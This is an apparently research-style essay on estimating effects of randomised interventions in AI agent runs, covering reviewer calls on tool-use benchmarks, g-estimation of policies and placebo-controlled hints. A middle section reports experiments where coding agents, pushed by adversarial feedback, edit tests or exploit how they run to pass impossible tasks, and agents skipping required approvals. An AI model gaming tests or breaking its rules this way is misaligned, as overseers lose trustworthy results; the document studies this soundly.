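The simplest estimate for a group would subtract the success rate after unreviewed calls from the rate after reviewed ones. To get more precision from the same runs, Sawarni and colleagues use an augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator, which combines weighting by the chance of assignment with predictions of the outcome. Let $e$ be the chance of review, and let $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ be the predicted outcomes with and without review, given the history. Each decision point gets a score:

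$$D = \hat m_1 - \hat m_0 + \frac{A}{e}\,(Y - \hat m_1) - \frac{1-A}{1-e}\,(Y - \hat m_0)$$

The difference $\hat m_1 - \hat m_0$ is the predicted effect. The remaining terms correct it using the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes. Only one of these terms applies at each decision point, depending on whether a review took place. The estimate for a group is the average score over its decision points.

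Take calls with a 50% chance of review, after which runs succeed 70% of the time with review and 60% without. The true effect is 0.10. If the predictions are correct, a reviewed call in a successful run scores $0.7 - 0.6 + 2 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.7$. If a bad model predicts 0.5 both with and without review, the same call scores $0 + 2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. These are all the cases:

| Decision and outcome | Share of decisions | Score with correct predictions | Score with predictions of 0.5 |
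|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, success | 35% | 0.7 | 1 |
| Reviewed, failure | 15% | −1.3 | −1 |
| Not reviewed, success | 30% | −0.7 | −1 |
| Not reviewed, failure | 20% | 1.3 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With correct predictions, the average is $0.35 \times 0.7 - 0.15 \times 1.3 - 0.30 \times 0.7 + 0.20 \times 1.3 = 0.10$. With the bad predictions, it is $0.35 - 0.15 - 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.10$, even though the bad model predicts that review has no effect.

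This works for any prediction $r_a(h)$ made without data from the run in question. When the assignment probability $g(a \mid h)$ is known, the correction has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = a\}}{g(a \mid h)}\,\big(Y - r_a(h)\big)\,\Big|\,H_t = h\right] = m_g(h,a) - r_a(h)$$

which is exactly the amount by which the prediction was wrong. Qian proved a similar result for the estimators in the phone-prompt setting.

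Good predictions still make the estimate more precise. In the earlier example, half the runs are hard and succeed 20% of the time alone and 30% with review, and half are easy and succeed 80% and 90% of the time. Predictions that ignore difficulty give scores with a variance of 0.98. Correct predictions for each kind of run reduce the variance to 0.62. Without them, the experiment would need nearly 60% more runs for the same precision.

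Sawarni and colleagues made their predictions with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They divided the runs into five parts, keeping all calls from a run in the same part, and predicted the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the other four. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorize a run's outcome and predict it perfectly, which would reduce the gap between outcome and prediction, and therefore the correction, to zero.

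The scores are protected against bad predictions only if the analyst also uses the correct chance of review. Suppose a fault in the harness sends 60% of calls to review while the analyst still assumes 50%. With the predictions of 0.5, the scores now average $0.6 \times 2 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.16$ instead of 0.10. Correct predictions would still give 0.10, but the analyst can't rely on the predictions being correct.

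### Why the margin of error is based on runs

Calls in the same run share its final outcome, so one chance event can change all their scores. Suppose a run has eight calls, six of them reviewed, and the model predicts 0.5 throughout. If the run succeeds, the six reviewed calls score +1 and the other two score −1, for a total of +4. If the customer gives up near the end and the run fails, all eight scores flip sign and the total is −4.

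Sawarni and colleagues therefore add up the scores within each run before they measure how much the results vary. With $N$ matching decision points in the whole experiment and an estimated effect of $\hat\tau$, run $i$ contributes

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in \text{run } i,\ H_{it} \in G} (D_{it} - \hat\tau)$$

and the standard error is approximately $\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}$. Because each call has its own coin toss, scores within a run don't simply copy one another, and treating the calls as independent might not change the margin of error much. But the scores can still be correlated, for example when one review makes another redundant, and a calculation based on runs allows for that.

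The calculation assumes that the runs are independent of one another. On ToolSandbox, each agent attempts each of the 129 scenarios 24 times. The intervals are reasonable for new attempts at the same scenarios, but they may be too narrow for new scenarios, because the effect of a review could differ between scenarios. Results for a tool that matters in only a few of the 129 scenarios give particularly little evidence about other tasks.

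### Which calls benefited

On τ-bench Retail, reviewing either reads (calls that only look something up) or writes (calls that change the database) raised GPT-5 nano's estimated success rate. Among the reads, Sawarni and colleagues found gains from reviewing calls that identify the customer or retrieve order details, but the 95% confidence interval for catalogue lookups included zero. Among the individual write tools, the intervals were above zero for cancelling an order and changing its items, but included zero for changing the payment.

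For Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimated effect across all reads was close to zero. Lookups of account details were the exception, with an interval entirely above zero. A shop that relied on the overall figure might stop reviewing these lookups too.

Reviewing a lookup helps even though a lookup changes nothing in the database. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had concluded from recorded runs, without random assignment, that deviations in lookups hardly matter. It measured how much the numbers of writes and lookups in each run differed from those in a successful reference run, then used a regression to relate both differences to success. For GPT-5 on τ-bench Retail, each additional mismatch in the number of writes went with 65% lower odds of success. Each additional mismatch in lookups went with 1% lower odds, which could easily be chance. SABER's safeguard therefore asks the user for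 confirmation only before writes.

The two findings are compatible. An agent can make the right number of lookups and still retrieve the wrong order, an error the regression doesn't measure. The regression also compares runs with the same mismatch in writes, so it leaves out much of the harm from bad lookups that cause wrong writes. The estimated effect of randomly reviewing lookups includes that harm, because the experiment measures success at the end of the run, whatever happened in between. The agents also differed, and GPT-5 nano may make more lookup mistakes than GPT-5.

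ToolSandbox shows a similar contrast between a group of tools and one tool within it. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues suggest the timestamp tool as a candidate for targeted review.

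These estimates measure the value of handing a call to this particular reviewer. GPT-6 Luna is a stronger model than either agent and could replace calls, so part of the gain may come from having a better model take that step. A weaker reviewer, or one that could only comment on calls, might produce a much smaller gain.

Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested a reviewer of that more limited kind in *Reinforced Agent*, and their results show what an experiment misses when it reviews every call. In their experiments on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the agent was GPT-4o, and another copy of GPT-4o reviewed each proposed call and sent back feedback until it found no errors, up to five times. On retail tasks, the success rate was 62.9% without the reviewer, 62.6% when the reviewer had general instructions, and 58.5% when it had instructions written for the benchmark. On telecom tasks, the success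 rate was 41.2% without the reviewer, 64.0% with the general instructions, and 59.6% with the benchmark-specific ones.

The flat retail result could mean that the reviews did nothing, or that useful and harmful reviews cancelled out. Across the benchmark, policy violations fell from 31% of failures to 18% with the reviewer, while needlessly wordy replies rose from 10% to 27%. This suggests some cancelling out, but only randomly assigning reviews at each call could show where they helped or hurt.

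Ta and colleagues also measured repairs and new errors on BFCL, a benchmark of single-step tool calls. With the model o3-mini as reviewer, they report that feedback corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct answers, a ratio of about three to one. By the formula $p > d/(r+d)$ from the critic experiment, such a reviewer helps only if the agent fails more than 24% of the time. The agent failed about 9% of the tests in which it had to call a tool, so accuracy should have fallen by about 7 points. Instead, it was about a point higher with the reviewer. The 11.7% therefore can't be a share of all the agent's correct answers on those tests, and the three-to-one ratio is a poor guide to whether the reviewer is worth using.

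### How much weight the results can bear

The timestamp group is one of 49 overlapping groups that Sawarni and colleagues report for each agent on ToolSandbox, and each 95% interval is calculated as if it were the only comparison. If reviews had no effect on any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would still exclude zero on average. The timestamp interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018. A Bonferroni correction for 49 comparisons widens the interval to about −2.7 to 16.5. That correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, but the uncorrected interval is too narrow. An estimate that stands out among 49 is also likely to be too high, because luck helps to make it stand out.

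The data also don't establish that timestamp calls gain more than the rest of their group. The group's average gain, 1.8 points, lies inside the timestamp tool's interval. Showing a larger gain would require an estimate of the difference between the tool and the rest of its group, with an interval for that difference. The same is true of Claude Haiku 5.5 and its account lookups.

We can conclude very little about the least common tools. For the tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, GPT-5 nano's interval covers both large losses and large gains, and Claude Haiku 5.5 never proposed that call. Dividing the same runs into more groups adds no information here, because it leaves fewer calls in each group.

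The benchmark's scores can also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found wrong answer keys in τ-bench. In one retail task, the official solution exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. A reviewer that enforced the policy would turn a scored success into a scored failure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) reports 92 disagreements between the automatic scoring and experts who checked 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including τ²-Bench. Random assignment spreads badly scored tasks evenly between reviewed and unreviewed calls, but any left in the experiment still distort the measured effect. If a wrong key makes success impossible with or without review, the measured effect on that task is zero, which shrinks the average.

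Both agents are small models, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the most capable models may already have saturated these benchmarks. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to fix, but the reviewer can still replace a correct call with a wrong one. The gains for GPT-5 nano may therefore not carry over to stronger agents, and Sawarni and colleagues leave open whether the effects shrink as agents improve.

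They recommend using the estimates to choose a few tools, then testing those tools in new randomised trials with the comparisons fixed in advance. Such trials may have to be large. The timestamp interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points from 3,096 runs. With the same mix of scenarios, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6.9 points at the usual 5% level would require about 4,300 runs. Detecting half that gain would require about 17,000. Trials that used only scenarios in which the agent often builds timestamps would need considerably fewer runs.

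## Adversarial feedback in coding tasks and policies that were never run

An experimenter can also randomise an intervention meant to cause harm. Sawarni and colleagues used the same coin-toss design to find out when a coding agent is most likely to break a rule after feedback encouraging it to do so. The effect was largest late in a run, but the runs that last that long differ from the rest, so the timing is hard to interpret. The tool-call results also didn't show what would happen if someone intervened by a fixed rule instead of a coin toss. Experimenters can estimate this from the randomised runs, but only with an extra assumption.

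### Rule-breaking after failed submissions

The tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark designed to make rule-breaking easy to detect. It uses existing programming problems with tests altered so that no correct program can pass them. For example, one test might require a function to return 4 and another might require it to return 5 for the same input. An agent that passes both must have edited the tests or exploited the way they run.

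Sawarni and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 Flash, a small model, 103 of these problems, six times each with the original tests and six times with contradictory ones. The agent had up to six actions per run. With each action, it could submit code or stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failed submissions, the harness added, with equal probability, either a neutral note or adversarial feedback encouraging the agent to edit the tests. The agent's instructions prohibited such edits and did not allow notes to override the rules.

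A run ended when the agent succeeded, reported the tests, broke the rule or used up its six actions. The outcome is 1 if the harness detected a violation and 0 otherwise, so here a positive effect is a harmful one. Of the 1,236 runs, 18 had no final outcome, which left 1,218 for the analysis. These are the estimated effects of adversarial feedback, with later feedback still random:

| Decision point | Increase in violations (points) | 95% interval |
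|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half the tests pass | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests pass | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The estimate rises by 6.1 points from the first failure to the fifth. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for this difference would run from about −1 to 13, so the rise could be due to chance. The 5.4-point difference by share of tests passing is better supported, with an interval from about 1.4 to 9.4.

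That doesn't mean passing more tests makes the agent easier to influence. The coin toss makes the comparison within each group fair, but runs weren't assigned to groups at random. When the tests contradict each other, a correct program passes all but the impossible ones, so in many runs in the 80% group, the agent may have finished the honest work and be able to improve its score only by breaking the rule.

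The size of these effects probably also depends on the agent's instructions. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 broke the rules on 92% of one set of contradictory problems when it had loose instructions, but on only 1% when it had strict instructions, which told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. Looser instructions in the feedback experiment might have made the agent more receptive to adversarial feedback, or made it break the rule so often anyway that the feedback added little.

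### Why the fifth failure is not just a later first failure

A run reaches a fifth failure only if the agent has not yet succeeded, reported the fault or broken the rule. This selection alone could produce the pattern in the table, even if the timing of the feedback makes no difference. Suppose adversarial feedback raises the violation rate by 9 percentage points on hard problems and has no effect on easy ones, whenever it arrives. If a third of first failures are on hard problems, the average effect after a first failure is 3 points. If the agent then solves the easy problems within a few attempts, nearly all fifth failures are on hard problems, and the average effect after a fifth failure is almost 9 points.

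The changing mix of runs can also hide an effect of timing. If the agent gives in to early feedback, the run ends, so the runs that reach a fifth failure are those in which the agent ignored any earlier adversarial feedback. If feedback were sent only once, late in the run, the mix would be different because it would include runs that earlier feedback would have ended.

The option to report the tests matters for the same reason. When Zhong and colleagues offered agents a similar option on a set of harder software tasks, GPT-5's rate of rule-breaking fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The runs that remain by the fifth failure can therefore be very different for two agents with the same options.

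Medical trials that follow patients' survival have a related problem. According to *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, a treatment's measured effect can differ between periods solely because each period includes only the patients still alive. Such trials usually randomise only once, at the start, so the surviving treated patients may no longer be comparable with the surviving untreated ones. Sawarni and colleagues avoid that part of the problem by randomising again after every failure. This makes the comparison at each failure fair, but the comparisons at the first and fifth failures still cover different sets of runs.

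The agent also has only one attempt left after the fifth failure, compared with five after the first. The feedback may differ too, because some of the adversarial notes were fixed text and others came from a model that saw the current code, the test results and earlier notes. A late note from that model could be more persuasive because the model had more information to use.

The two estimates also differ in whether later feedback can mask the effect. A run that gets neutral feedback after its first failure may still get adversarial feedback later. If it reaches all four remaining decision points, the chance of at least one adversarial note is 94%. If one such note does as much harm as several, the later notes will mask much of the first one's effect. This can't happen with feedback after the fifth failure, because no notes follow it.

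Zhong and colleagues have some evidence about repeated failure that avoids the problem of a changing mix. They compared whole runs with one submission to whole runs with several submissions and feedback, and the average rate of rule-breaking across models rose from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, but extra submissions also give them more chances to cheat.

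Even if a late note has a larger effect, sending notes late may cause fewer violations in total, because fewer runs last long enough to get one. A note after the fifth failure causes more violations overall than a note after the first only if more than about 35% (3.3 divided by 9.4) of the runs that fail once go on to fail five times. This estimate is rough because both effects come from an experiment in which runs also received other notes. A proper answer would compare two rules on the same set of tasks, one that sends a single note after the first failure and one that sends a single note after the fifth, if there is one.

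### Why blips do not add up to a policy's gain

Comparing such rules requires two quantities besides the blip with randomised continuation. The blip with no later intervention is the effect of intervening now if nobody intervenes again:

$$b(h;0) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_t(1;0) - Y_t(0;0) \mid H_t = h\,]$$

The 0 after the semicolon stands for a continuation without interventions. The blip is useful to someone who has one review left and wants to know whether to use it now. For a group of decision points, Sawarni and colleagues average the blip over the histories that occurred in the experiment, which may include earlier interventions.

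The policy gain is the effect of following a rule throughout a run. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected outcome under an intervention policy $\pi$. If $\pi_G$ intervenes at every decision point in a group $G$ and nowhere else, and $\pi_0$ never intervenes, the gain is

$$\Delta(G) = V(\pi_G) - V(\pi_0)$$

For the shop, $\pi_G$ might review every proposed cancellation and let all other calls through. The gain is an average over all runs, including those without cancellations, whereas a group's blip is an average over decision points.

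A group can have a large blip and a gain of zero. For example, one group in the coding experiment consists of failures that follow earlier adversarial feedback. If a policy sends adversarial feedback only in this group, no run ever receives the earlier feedback needed to enter it, so the policy never sends any and its gain is zero.

Adding up individual effects can also give the wrong total gain. In the earlier two-call example, the run succeeds 50% of the time with no review and 70% of the time with one or both calls reviewed. Reviewing either call alone adds 20 percentage points, so the effects sum to 40, but reviewing both adds only 20.

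In this example, the two blips with randomised continuation are 10 points each and add up to the correct gain. This always happens with two fixed decision points and a fair coin, but not always with more. If the run has three calls and one review is as good as several, each blip is 5 points. The blips then add up to 15 points, but reviewing all three calls gains 20. Reviews that change the number of later calls complicate the sum further.

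An analyst could avoid adding anything up by using only the runs in which every coin toss matched the policy, but if each run contains many calls, too few runs will match throughout.

### Structural nested mean models and g-estimation

A structural nested mean model uses the other runs too, by assuming a formula for the blip. The formula doesn't describe how the agent behaves or how often it succeeds without help. Sawarni and colleagues use a linear formula:

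$$b(h;\pi) = f(h)^\top \beta$$

Here $f(h)$ is a list of features of the history, and $\beta$ contains the weights the analyst must estimate. The model for τ-bench Retail has 24 features, including the proposed tool, whether an earlier call returned an error and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. It has separate weights for four stages of the conversation, such as the stage before the agent has identified the customer. The model for the coding experiment has nine features, including the share of tests passing, and separate weights after each failure.

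G-estimation finds the weights by working backwards from the last decision. The table shows how this works for the run with two calls, when a coin toss decides whether to review each one. The figures are average success rates in percent:

| First call | Second call | Observed | Without the second review | Without either review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | Not reviewed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
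| Not reviewed | Reviewed | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewed | Not reviewed | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Reviewed | Reviewed | 70 | 70 | 50 |

1. Start with the second call, since no review can follow it. If the first call went unreviewed, reviewing the second raises success from 50% to 70%. If the first call had a review, a second one makes no difference.
2. Subtract 20 points from the runs in which only the second call had a review. The results now estimate what would have happened if nobody had reviewed the second call.
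3. Use these adjusted results to compare runs with and without a review of the first call. They average 70% and 50%, so the blip with no later review is 20 points.
4. Subtract those 20 points from the runs with a reviewed first call. Every group now averages 50%, which is the value of never reviewing.

The analyst applies these corrections to individual runs, so if a run succeeded after a review of only the second call, its outcome changes from 1 to 0.8. No real run can score 0.8, but the average over many runs is correct.

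To find the value of reviewing both calls, the analyst corrects the results in the other direction, adding the effect of the second review to the runs without one. This raises the first group from 50% to 70% and leaves the third at 70%. All four groups now average 70%, so the value of reviewing both calls is 70%, a gain of 20 points. The blip for the first call is zero when a review of the second is certain to follow, but it was 20 points under the other continuation, so each policy needs its own set of weights.

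Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, give the general formula, which comes from Robins:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\,Y + \sum_t \{\pi(H_t) - A_t\}\, b(H_t;\pi)\Big]$$

$A_t$ is 1 if the coin toss led to an intervention, and $\pi(H_t)$ is 1 if the policy would have intervened. When the two are equal, the formula makes no correction. It adds the blip when only the policy would have intervened, and subtracts it when only the coin toss led to an intervention. Evaluating a policy that reviews only cancellations therefore means subtracting the effects of all the other reviews in the experiment, so the estimate depends on the blips for every kind of call.

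The policy would lead to different histories from those in the experiment, but the formula accounts for this by replacing the coin tosses with the policy one at a time, starting from the last. When it replaces the toss at a given call, the earlier tosses are still random, so the experiment has the right mix of histories up to that call. The blip for that call already includes what would follow under the policy.

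In real data, few runs share exactly the same history, so the analyst can't compare groups as neatly as in the table. G-estimation relies instead on the coin toss being unrelated to anything that came before it. If the analyst has subtracted the right effects for the current and later interventions, what remains of the outcome should be unrelated to the current toss. With $e$ for the chance of intervention, the weights must satisfy

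$$\mathbb{E}_g\Big[(A_t - e)\,f(H_t)\Big(Y - \sum_{j>t}\{A_j - \pi(H_j)\}\,b(H_j;\pi) - (A_t - e)\,b(H_t;\pi)\Big)\Big] = 0$$

This gives one linear equation for each weight. In the coding experiment, each decision point occurs at most once per run, so the analyst can solve for the weights backward from the fifth failure to the first. A customer-service run can contain several calls within one stage, and those calls share their weights. Sawarni and colleagues therefore adapted the method to also account for later calls in the same stage.

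Lewis and Syrgkanis reduce the noise by using machine learning to predict the outcome and the later corrections from the current history, then analyzing the prediction errors. As with the weighted estimator, poor predictions make the results less precise but do not bias them when the analyst knows the chances of intervention.

Randomisation also solves a problem with medical records. Vansteelandt and Joffe explain that the blips in these models describe the treatment's effect on patients who received it. Predicting the results of a policy requires a further assumption, that the treatment would have worked equally well, on average, for patients with the same history who did not receive it. Randomisation makes this true because only chance determines which of these patients receive the treatment.

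### What happens when the blip model is wrong

*Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) notes that this kind of estimation needs a model that correctly describes how the effect depends on the history. Randomisation can't guarantee that this model, the formula for the blip, is right.

In the example with two calls, suppose the analyst's model leaves out the first review when estimating the effect of the second. The second review truly adds 20 points when the first call was not reviewed and zero when it was, so the model's estimate is 10 points in both cases. Subtracting 10 points from every run with a reviewed second call leaves averages of 65% for runs with a reviewed first call and 55% for the others. The estimated gain from reviewing only the first call is then 10 points instead of 20. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

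Comparing the model with the weighted estimator would not reveal this mistake. The weighted estimator measures the blip under randomised continuation, where later reviews are random, and both methods then give 10 points for each call. Sawarni and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost identical results under randomised continuation. They explain that when the chance of intervention is constant, even a wrong linear model gives the best linear approximation to the true blips. They also caution that this agreement would not show that a model is right for other continuations.

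Vansteelandt and Joffe describe the same averaging for a single treatment. If the model assumes a constant effect when the effect varies, the estimate is a weighted average of the true effects, which can still be useful. With several treatments, the analyst subtracts that average from the outcomes of individual runs, which removes too much from some and too little from others. These errors carry over into the estimates for earlier decisions.

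Ordinary estimation errors carry over in the same way. Lewis and Syrgkanis show that their error bound can grow exponentially with the number of treatments when each treatment strongly predicts later ones. The bound grows much more slowly when that dependence fades quickly. Independent coin tosses remove the most obvious source of dependence, but some remains if a review changes which calls the agent makes next.

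The models for the agent experiments are simplifications too. In the retail model, a review can be worth less after an earlier review changed a proposal, but one earlier correction has the same effect as five. For ToolSandbox, Sawarni and colleagues chose which weights to share across stages after examining how sparse the data were, and their intervals don't include the uncertainty from that choice.

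### Nine policies tested directly

The most direct way to check the model's estimate of a policy's gain is to run the policy. Sawarni and colleagues ran nine policies for GPT-5 nano on τ-bench Retail, each reviewing every call of one kind and no others. Seven of these kinds were lookups or database changes, one was calculations and one was handoffs to a human. They ran each policy 456 times and compared the results with estimates from the 2,280 randomised runs.

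Both methods showed a gain for all nine policies, and their 95% intervals overlapped for every policy. The direct estimate was inside the model's interval for eight of the nine.

That is about as much agreement as one would expect from a correct model. The direct estimates have errors too, so even a correct model's interval should sometimes miss them. If the two methods had independent errors and equal standard errors, the interval would contain the direct estimate about 83% of the time, or for 7.5 of the nine policies on average.

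The check could still miss errors of several percentage points. If about half the runs succeed, the difference in success rate between 456 runs under a policy and 456 unreviewed runs has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Matching the runs by task could reduce this margin. The nine results are also not independent. The model's estimates all come from the same randomised runs and share one estimate for never reviewing. If the direct estimates also share one set of unreviewed runs, an unusually bad result in that set would make all nine policies look better.

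All nine policies also choose calls by type alone, so none reviews a call only after an earlier error or correction. Such a policy would depend more on how the model represents the history. This check also left out ToolSandbox and the coding experiment, whose models use different features.

The nine direct tests took 4,104 runs, excluding any unreviewed runs for comparison. That is nearly twice the size of the randomised experiment, and using the model instead saves more runs as the number of policies grows. Testing a policy for each of ToolSandbox's 49 groups with 456 runs each would take more than 22,000 runs, compared with the 3,096 randomised runs that Sawarni and colleagues used for each agent. A team with many candidate policies could use the model to narrow them down, then test the most promising one directly before relying on it.

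## Targeted messages against uninformative ones

In the coding experiment, the alternative to adversarial feedback was a neutral note, not silence. Any message inserted into a run interrupts the agent and may prompt it to rethink its plan, whatever the message contains. A placebo is a message that copies the form of the real one without its useful content. With $\mu$ for the average outcome, the effect of a hint splits into two parts:

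$$\mu_{\text{hint}} - \mu_{\text{none}} = (\mu_{\text{hint}} - \mu_{\text{placebo}}) + (\mu_{\text{placebo}} - \mu_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the message's content, and the second is the effect of getting any message. A team needs the total on the left to decide whether to send hints, and the first bracket to understand why its hints work.

### What an empty message can do

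*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured both parts. In each task, a team of agents prepared an operation, and the last agent chose whether to check a requirement (such as an approval) and then proceed, to proceed directly, or to do nothing. Zhu saved the team's history and continued from it under three conditions, in which the last agent saw its teammates' real message, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. Zhu then tried the chosen action in a safe version of the task, where the requirement was met, and a risky version, where it wasn't.

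In 960 matched comparisons with teams of four, the last agent completed the safe version 55.9% of the time with no message, 65.9% with the placebo and 96.5% with the real message. In the risky version, it broke the rules 1.0% of the time with no message, 5.0% with the placebo and 21.4% with the real message. The placebo alone raised success by 10 percentage points and violations by 4. Receiving any message may simply have made the agent more likely to act, which would raise both rates.

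A placebo made much less difference in *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), which tests whether simulated investors keep to an assigned persona. A measure of how clearly the agent showed its persona was 66.5% without reminders, 87.3% with a reminder at every step, and 62.7% when regulatory boilerplate of the same length replaced each reminder. The effect of a placebo evidently varies, so experimenters have to measure it.

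Placebo messages can also be built in different ways. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) included a copy of the real message with its words shuffled. This keeps the vocabulary the same, but gibberish may itself confuse an agent. The placebo's length can also matter. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), padding a neutral message to the length of a real error message reduced the estimated effect of the error's meaning by about a seventh, from 2.84 to 2.43 on the paper's scale.

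### Finding out where runs fail

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a placebo in *Beyond End-to-End Success* to test one explanation for an agent's failures. In their security task, the agent has to find a piece of state, complete eight other steps and then reuse what it found. A run could fail because the agent lost track of the state or because it never found it.

To tell these apart, Shao and colleagues defined checkpoints, events that mark progress through the task. A run passes a checkpoint only when the evidence appears in its record, so trying to find the state doesn't count. In 15 early runs across three versions of the task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded five times and found the state six times. Nine of its ten failures therefore happened before it had a state to reuse.

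Their first intervention came too late to address this. It gave the agent back a state it had already found, and both runs got that far in only two of five pairs. All four of those runs succeeded, with or without the intervention.

Shao and colleagues then moved the intervention to just after the agent's second completed command. The new hint cleared up a confusion that, judging by the failed runs, had kept the agent from looking in the right place, but it didn't reveal the state. The placebo had the same number of bytes and lines but no relevant guidance. After a pilot with five seeds, they fixed both texts and the analysis, then used 92 new environment seeds, each generating one instance of the task. The agent ran three times per seed, once with no message, once with the hint and once with the placebo.

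The primary outcome was whether the run found the state, because that was what the hint should change. Success at the whole task was secondary because it also depends on later steps, where unrelated failures can hide the hint's effect. Choosing the primary outcome in advance stops an analyst from picking whichever result looks better.

### Why a run must reach the trigger

Including runs that end before the message is due dilutes the measured effect, as does including runs that never reach a cancellation. Online shops face the same problem when they test a video on a product page that only some visitors reach. Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, explain that an analyst can compare only the visitors who reach the page, as long as the assignment doesn't affect who gets there. The result then applies only to those visitors.

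The hint study meets that condition because the three runs receive the same treatment until the second command finishes. The runs share a task, but each starts from the beginning, so the agent may make different choices before the trigger. Keeping only pairs in which both runs reach the trigger doesn't favour the hint or the placebo, but it overrepresents seeds on which runs usually get that far.

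Suppose half the seeds are easy and half are hard, and 90% of runs reach the trigger on easy seeds but only 30% on hard ones. Both runs in a pair reach it on 81% of easy seeds and 9% of hard seeds, so if only those pairs are kept, 90% of them come from easy seeds. If the hint adds 20 points on hard seeds and nothing on easy ones, its average effect would be 10 points if every run could receive it, but the kept pairs would show a gain of only 2 points.

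An early trigger largely avoids this problem, and the main study lost no pairs to runs that failed to reach it. It did lose pairs to crashes in the experiment's own software, which ended five placebo runs and two runs without a message, but no hint runs. Leaving out crashed runs could bias the comparison if the agent's behaviour after a message affects the chance of a crash. Wong and colleagues warn about such one-sided losses and recommend comparing dropout between the groups at each stage.

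The five lost placebo runs make little difference to this comparison. Without those pairs, the hint's advantage is 30 percentage points. The hint run found the state in all five, so the advantage over all 92 seeds would be 28 points if every lost placebo run would also have found it, and 34 if none would have.

### The exact McNemar test

These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which got the same seeds and the same messages:

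| Model and outcome | With hint | With placebo | Only hint run succeeded | Only placebo run succeeded | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash, found the state | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 29 pairs | 3 pairs | 0.0000026 |
| 2.5 Flash, finished the task | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 29 pairs | 3 pairs | 0.0000026 |
| 3.7 Flash, found the state | 72 of 91 (79.1%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) | 1 pair | 19 pairs | 0.00004 |
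| 3.7 Flash, finished the task | 28 of 91 (30.8%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) | 14 pairs | 26 pairs | 0.081 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, those in which one run succeeded and the other failed. If the two messages have the same effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs favouring the hint and $c$ favouring the placebo, the two-sided p-value is

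$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this is the chance that 32 coin tosses split 29 to 3 or more unevenly, which is $2 \times (1 + 32 + 496 + 4{,}960)/2^{32}$, or about 1 in 390,000.

Some discordant pairs reflect only chance differences between runs. These don't bias the test, but they make an effect harder to detect. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the placebo led by 12 finished tasks, with the discordant pairs split 26 to 14. A split of 12 to 0 would give the same lead but a p-value of 0.0005 instead of 0.081.

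The exact test is also stricter than its 5% threshold suggests. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in thousands of scenarios with up to 100 pairs, and it never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. That reduces the p-value from 0.081 to 0.060, still above the threshold.

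### A hint that helped one model and hurt the next

The hint raised the older model's chance of finding the state by 30 points and lowered the newer model's by 20. The newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, nearly always found the state with the placebo, so it had almost no room to improve. Shao and colleagues did not identify why the hint made it worse.

The effect of instructions given at the start of a task can also reverse between models. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a prompt that made the model commit to its premises raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score on eight questions by 0.21 and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. A different prompt hurt GPT-4.1-mini and helped GPT-5-mini. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports a prompt that did best on two earlier models but scored 2.4 points lower than a simpler one on GPT-5. A team that changes its model should therefore test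 its hints again.

The hint may also have made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to finish the task, but this is uncertain. The estimated effect is −13 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −26.5 to 0.2.

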